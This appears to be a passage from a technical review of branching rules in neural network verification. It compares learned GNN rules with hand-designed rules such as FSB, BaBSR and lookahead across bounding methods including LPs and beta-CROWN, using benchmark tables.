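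The second score is h·max(ν, 0) alone, which leaves out the bias.

De Palma and colleagues say the change is meant to favour splits that help both halves. As printed, the formula appears to do the opposite, since a split that helps only one half can still score well. This does limited harm because the scores only produce a shortlist.

FSB shortlists up to two neurons from each layer: the one with the highest first score and the one with the highest second score. Base has three ReLU layers, so the shortlist contains at most six of its 3,172 neurons. Deep has five ReLU layers, so its shortlist contains at most ten.

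FSB then splits on each shortlisted neuron and bounds both halves. LPs would be too slow, so it uses two formulas, Wong and Kolter's and the usually tighter CROWN, which each take one backward pass. It keeps the higher of the two bounds for each half and picks the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound. The GNN instead learned from the average of the two halves. In the worked example, r2 leads on both scores, so it is the only candidate and FSB finishes the proof in one split.

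### The GNN and FSB on the same problems

De Palma and colleagues compared the rules on the OVAL benchmark. They drew its problems, 100 each for Base, Wide and Deep, from Lu and Kumar's collection. Every rule used the same bounding method on the same model of GPU, with a limit of one hour per problem. They used the retrained GNN with its fail-safe. The mean times count an unsolved problem as a full hour.

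| Network | Rule | Mean time (s) | Mean subproblems | Unsolved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR's rule | 823 | 146,700 | 20 |
| Base | GNN | 634 | 92,904 | 14 |
| Base | FSB | 546 | 85,434 | 12 |
| Wide | BaBSR's rule | 524 | 67,496 | 11 |
| Wide | GNN | 275 | 25,337 | 6 |
| Wide | FSB | 247 | 20,324 | 6 |
| Deep | BaBSR's rule | 234 | 15,443 | 4 |
| Deep | GNN | 88 | 3,959 | 1 |
| Deep | FSB | 32 | 1,702 | 0 |

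FSB was faster than the GNN and used fewer subproblems on all three networks. Its mean time was 14 percent lower on Base, 10 percent lower on Wide and 63 percent lower on Deep.

A few problems account for much of the gap in mean time on Base and Deep. FSB solved two more problems than the GNN on Base, and those two contribute up to 72 of the 87 seconds between the means. On Deep, a single problem contributes up to 36 of the 56 seconds. On Wide, the 10 percent difference in mean time understates the difference on solved problems, because both rules left six problems unsolved. On the 94 that each solved, the GNN averaged about 62 seconds and FSB about 33.

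In this test, the GNN took 23 to 62 percent less time than BaBSR's rule, so it kept its advantage with a different bounding method, though only after retraining. FSB did as well or better without any training.

The choice of problems probably did not favour FSB. Lu and Kumar had selected them by how hard they were to solve with BaBSR, and FSB builds its shortlist from BaBSR-style scores, so the selection more likely put FSB at a disadvantage. Poor retraining of the GNN is also unlikely to explain FSB's advantage, since Kumar co-designed both methods.

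The same experiment shows that fewer subproblems do not always mean a faster proof. It included a version of BaBSR's rule with FSB's modified score but without the shortlist. On Deep, this version needed fewer subproblems than the original rule (13,573 against 15,443) but took longer, at 256 seconds. It split earlier layers more often, and after each such split the verifier had to recompute the intermediate bounds of more neurons. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) define the ideal rule as the one that minimizes total bounding time. They note that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation to this time, though it was a poor one in this comparison on Deep.

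### Computing bounds on a GPU

Gurobi solves LPs on CPUs. De Palma and colleagues instead split each LP into one piece per layer and gave neighbouring pieces separate copies of the variables they share. Multipliers penalize disagreement between the copies. Any multiplier values give a valid lower bound, and adjusting them step by step raises the bound towards the LP's optimal value. The verifier can therefore stop early with a slightly looser bound, and one GPU can handle hundreds of subproblems at once.

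With BaBSR's rule unchanged, this method cut the mean time on Base from 1,352 to 809 seconds, even though the mean number of subproblems rose from 7,014 to 166,478. However, when the verifier used only the fast one-pass formulas for the output bound, it left 66 of the 100 problems on Base unsolved.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the one-pass approach tight. CROWN replaces each triangle with one straight line above the ReLU and one below it, and carries a linear lower bound from the output back to the input. Its weakness is that it uses a split's condition, such as z ≥ 0, only to treat the neuron as on or off. β-CROWN includes the condition through a multiplier β.

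Suppose the output is x, with x between −1 and 1, and an earlier split has added the condition x ≥ 0. The true minimum is 0, but CROWN returns −1 because it minimizes over the whole interval. β-CROWN subtracts βx, which can only lower the output wherever x ≥ 0, so the result is a valid lower bound. The minimum of (1 − β)x over the interval is −|1 − β|, which is −1 when β is 0, −0.5 when β is 0.5, and 0, the true minimum, when β is 1.

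β-CROWN tunes the β values and the slopes α of the lower lines with a few steps of gradient ascent. With the best values and the same intermediate bounds as the LP, its bound equals the LP's. The verifier built on it, α,β-CROWN, won the field's 2021 international competition.

Wang and colleagues also collected results on the OVAL benchmark for many combinations of bounding method and branching rule. The table gives the mean time in seconds, with the mean number of branches in brackets.

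| Bounding | Branching | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | BaBSR's rule | 2,368 (1,021) | 2,871 (813) | 2,751 (401) |
| LP | GNN-online | 1,795 (565) | 1,367 (373) | 1,055 (132) |
| GPU multipliers | BaBSR's rule | 808 (195,480) | 506 (74,203) | 266 (12,723) |
| GPU multipliers | GNN | 662 (67,938) | 280 (17,896) | 95 (1,990) |
| GPU multipliers, improved | FSB | 309 (38,239) | 166 (11,214) | 10.5 (368) |
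| β-CROWN | BaBSR's rule | 226 (509,609) | 118 (217,691) | 6.1 (205) |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 (208,018) | 78 (116,913) | 5.7 (41) |

Most of these figures come from the methods' developers or from the 2020 competition, so the hardware differs between rows, which can affect the times greatly. BaBSR with LPs averages 2,751 seconds on Deep in this table, but 783 in De Palma and colleagues' test, which solved LPs for several subproblems in parallel on six processor cores. The fifth row also includes changes other than FSB, such as a method for deciding when tighter bounds are worth the extra time.

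The bounding method affected verification time more than the branching rule did. Replacing BaBSR's rule with the GNN reduced the time by 18 to 64 percent, depending on the network and the bounding method. Keeping BaBSR's rule and replacing LPs with β-CROWN made the verifier about 10 times faster on Base, 24 times on Wide and 450 times on Deep. β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule was also much faster than the GNN with the earlier GPU bounds on every network.

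The choice of branching rule still mattered once bounds could be computed quickly. With β-CROWN, FSB took 48 percent less time than BaBSR's rule on Base and 34 percent less on Wide. On Deep it saved only 7 percent, because the average proof there already took only about six seconds.

### Why cheap bounds weakened the case for the GNN

With LPs, the GNN's decision time of about 0.02 seconds on Base hardly mattered. β-CROWN with FSB spends an average of about 0.6 milliseconds per branch on Base, including the choice of neuron. At 0.02 seconds each, the 208,018 decisions in an average run would take 69 minutes, which is longer than the time limit. (The average on Deep is much higher, at 138 milliseconds, probably because a proof with 41 branches spreads its start-up costs over very few of them.)

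Batching removes much of this overhead. De Palma and colleagues ran the GNN on hundreds of subproblems at once on a GPU. Dividing their mean times by their subproblem counts gives 6.8 milliseconds per subproblem for the GNN on Base and 6.4 for FSB, so the GNN was only slightly slower. But their bounds took several milliseconds per subproblem, roughly ten times as long as β-CROWN's. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN only with BaBSR's rule and FSB, so their results do not show whether a batched GNN would keep up with β-CROWN's faster bounds.

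Fast bounds also removed the original reason for learning, which was that strong branching took too long to run. FSB tests a few splits directly, at most six on Base, by computing fast bounds for both halves of each split. It does this on the current subproblem, so it does not depend on whether the network or the images resemble a training set.

De Palma and colleagues ran their full verifier, which includes FSB, on two larger CIFAR-10 networks with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs. It left 5 percent of problems unsolved on the first network and 14 percent on the second, compared with 22 and 34 percent for BaBSR's rule with the basic GPU bounds. Other improvements in the full verifier account for part of the difference. FSB needed no preparation for either network. They did not run the GNN on these networks.

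Hand-designed rules have also been extended to other kinds of neuron. FSB can work with smooth functions such as the sigmoid if its scores and bounds are adapted. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a rule for networks with many types of nonlinear function. These functions have no natural dividing point like the ReLU's zero, so the paper's verifier also precomputes where to split each neuron's range. Lu and Kumar's GNN takes the ReLU triangle's measurements as input, so it would need new features for such networks.

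FSB never tests a neuron outside its shortlist, so it misses the best neuron in a layer if both scores underrate it. The GNN scores every ambiguous neuron and could in principle find that neuron.

### Learned rules after the first GNN

To speed up bounding, Jaeckle and colleagues trained a second GNN to propose values for the dual variables of the relaxation. Any permitted values give a valid lower bound, so a poor proposal makes the bound looser but cannot make a proof wrong. Each GNN reduced verification time when used alone, and the two worked best together. According to the abstract, the combination halved both verification time and the number of branches compared with several leading verifiers.

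In *Learning to Split* (December 2025), Maya Swisa and Guy Katz replaced the imitation of strong branching with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. They built their method into Marabou, a verifier that uses a constraint solver and runs on ordinary processors. The model's inputs include each neuron's limits and its scores under several hand-designed rules, such as BaBSR. The model learns first from those rules' choices and then from its own.

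The training signal is a penalty for each split. If k neurons are still undecided, the subtree below a split could contain up to 2^k − 1 further splits, and the penalty is the fraction of them that the verifier needed. Unlike strong branching, this penalty accounts for the whole subtree below a split.

Swisa and Katz tested the method on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with about two hours of training for each of two sets of problems.

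| Rule | Safety: mean time (s) | Safety: unsolved, of 170 | Robustness: mean time (s) | Robustness: unsolved, of 2,970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 693 | 23 | 328 | 122 |
| Polarity | 771 | 27 | 349 | 144 |
| BaBSR's rule | 776 | 25 | 377 | 176 |
| Pseudo-impact | 1,347 | 63 | 750 | 563 |

Polarity gives priority to neurons whose limits are balanced around zero, and pseudo-impact gives priority to neurons whose earlier splits had large effects. The reported time reductions for the learned rule range from 6 to 56 percent, but the 56 percent figure is relative to pseudo-impact, by far the weakest rule here. Compared with the best hand-designed rule in each set, the learned rule reduced time by 10 percent on safety and 6 percent on robustness.

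The abstract also reports fewer solver iterations, but the learned rule averaged more iterations than polarity in both sets. The test was also narrow, because Swisa and Katz trained a separate model for each set, used problems from the same networks for training and testing, and did not compare the method with FSB or a GNN. Their results support learning a rule when someone must check one network many times, which is the use they intended.

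### Branching rules in 2026

Hand-designed rules, rather than GNNs, remain the standard in two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), by Davis, Zhou and colleagues, FSB is the best rule available in α,β-CROWN, and pseudo-impact is the best in Marabou. A GNN did choose the splits in OVAL, a verifier that Wang and colleagues describe as a strong entrant in the 2020 competition.

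Davis and colleagues treat FSB as a search that looks one split ahead and extend it to two. In α,β-CROWN, their method takes the 15 neurons with the highest BaBSR scores and simulates a split on each. It then simulates a second split inside each half and scores the results. If the two halves of a split score p and q, the method adds a multiple of

p·q/(p + q + 1)

to the split's own score. This rewards balance: two halves that score 5 each give 2.3, while scores of 9 and 1 give only 0.8. Because these simulations are expensive, the verifier uses them only for the first five rounds of branching, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and then returns to FSB.

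On true properties that required splitting, lookahead's reported average speedups over FSB ranged from 15 to 24 percent across six image networks. The mean times in the same table imply smaller savings, between 8 and 22 percent, although on two networks lookahead's mean includes one problem that FSB did not solve. Lookahead solved no other additional problems. In Marabou, its effect on the number of solved problems varied more. Lookahead raised the number from 30 to 47 on one benchmark when combined with BaBSR's rule, but made little difference on several others.

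Davis and colleagues did not include a GNN in their experiments. They object that GNN rules need offline training and are usually tied to the distribution of their training data, which makes them hard to compare with general-purpose rules. The GNN's failure on handwritten digits fits this objection.

They do suggest that learned rules could instead choose the neurons that lookahead then tests. A GNN may be better suited to this than to making the final choice. The verifier would test several of its suggestions before splitting, so a wrong first choice would do little harm, and the GNN could suggest neurons that BaBSR ranks too low. It would still have to run fast enough to keep pace with the bound computation, and Davis and colleagues have not tested the idea.
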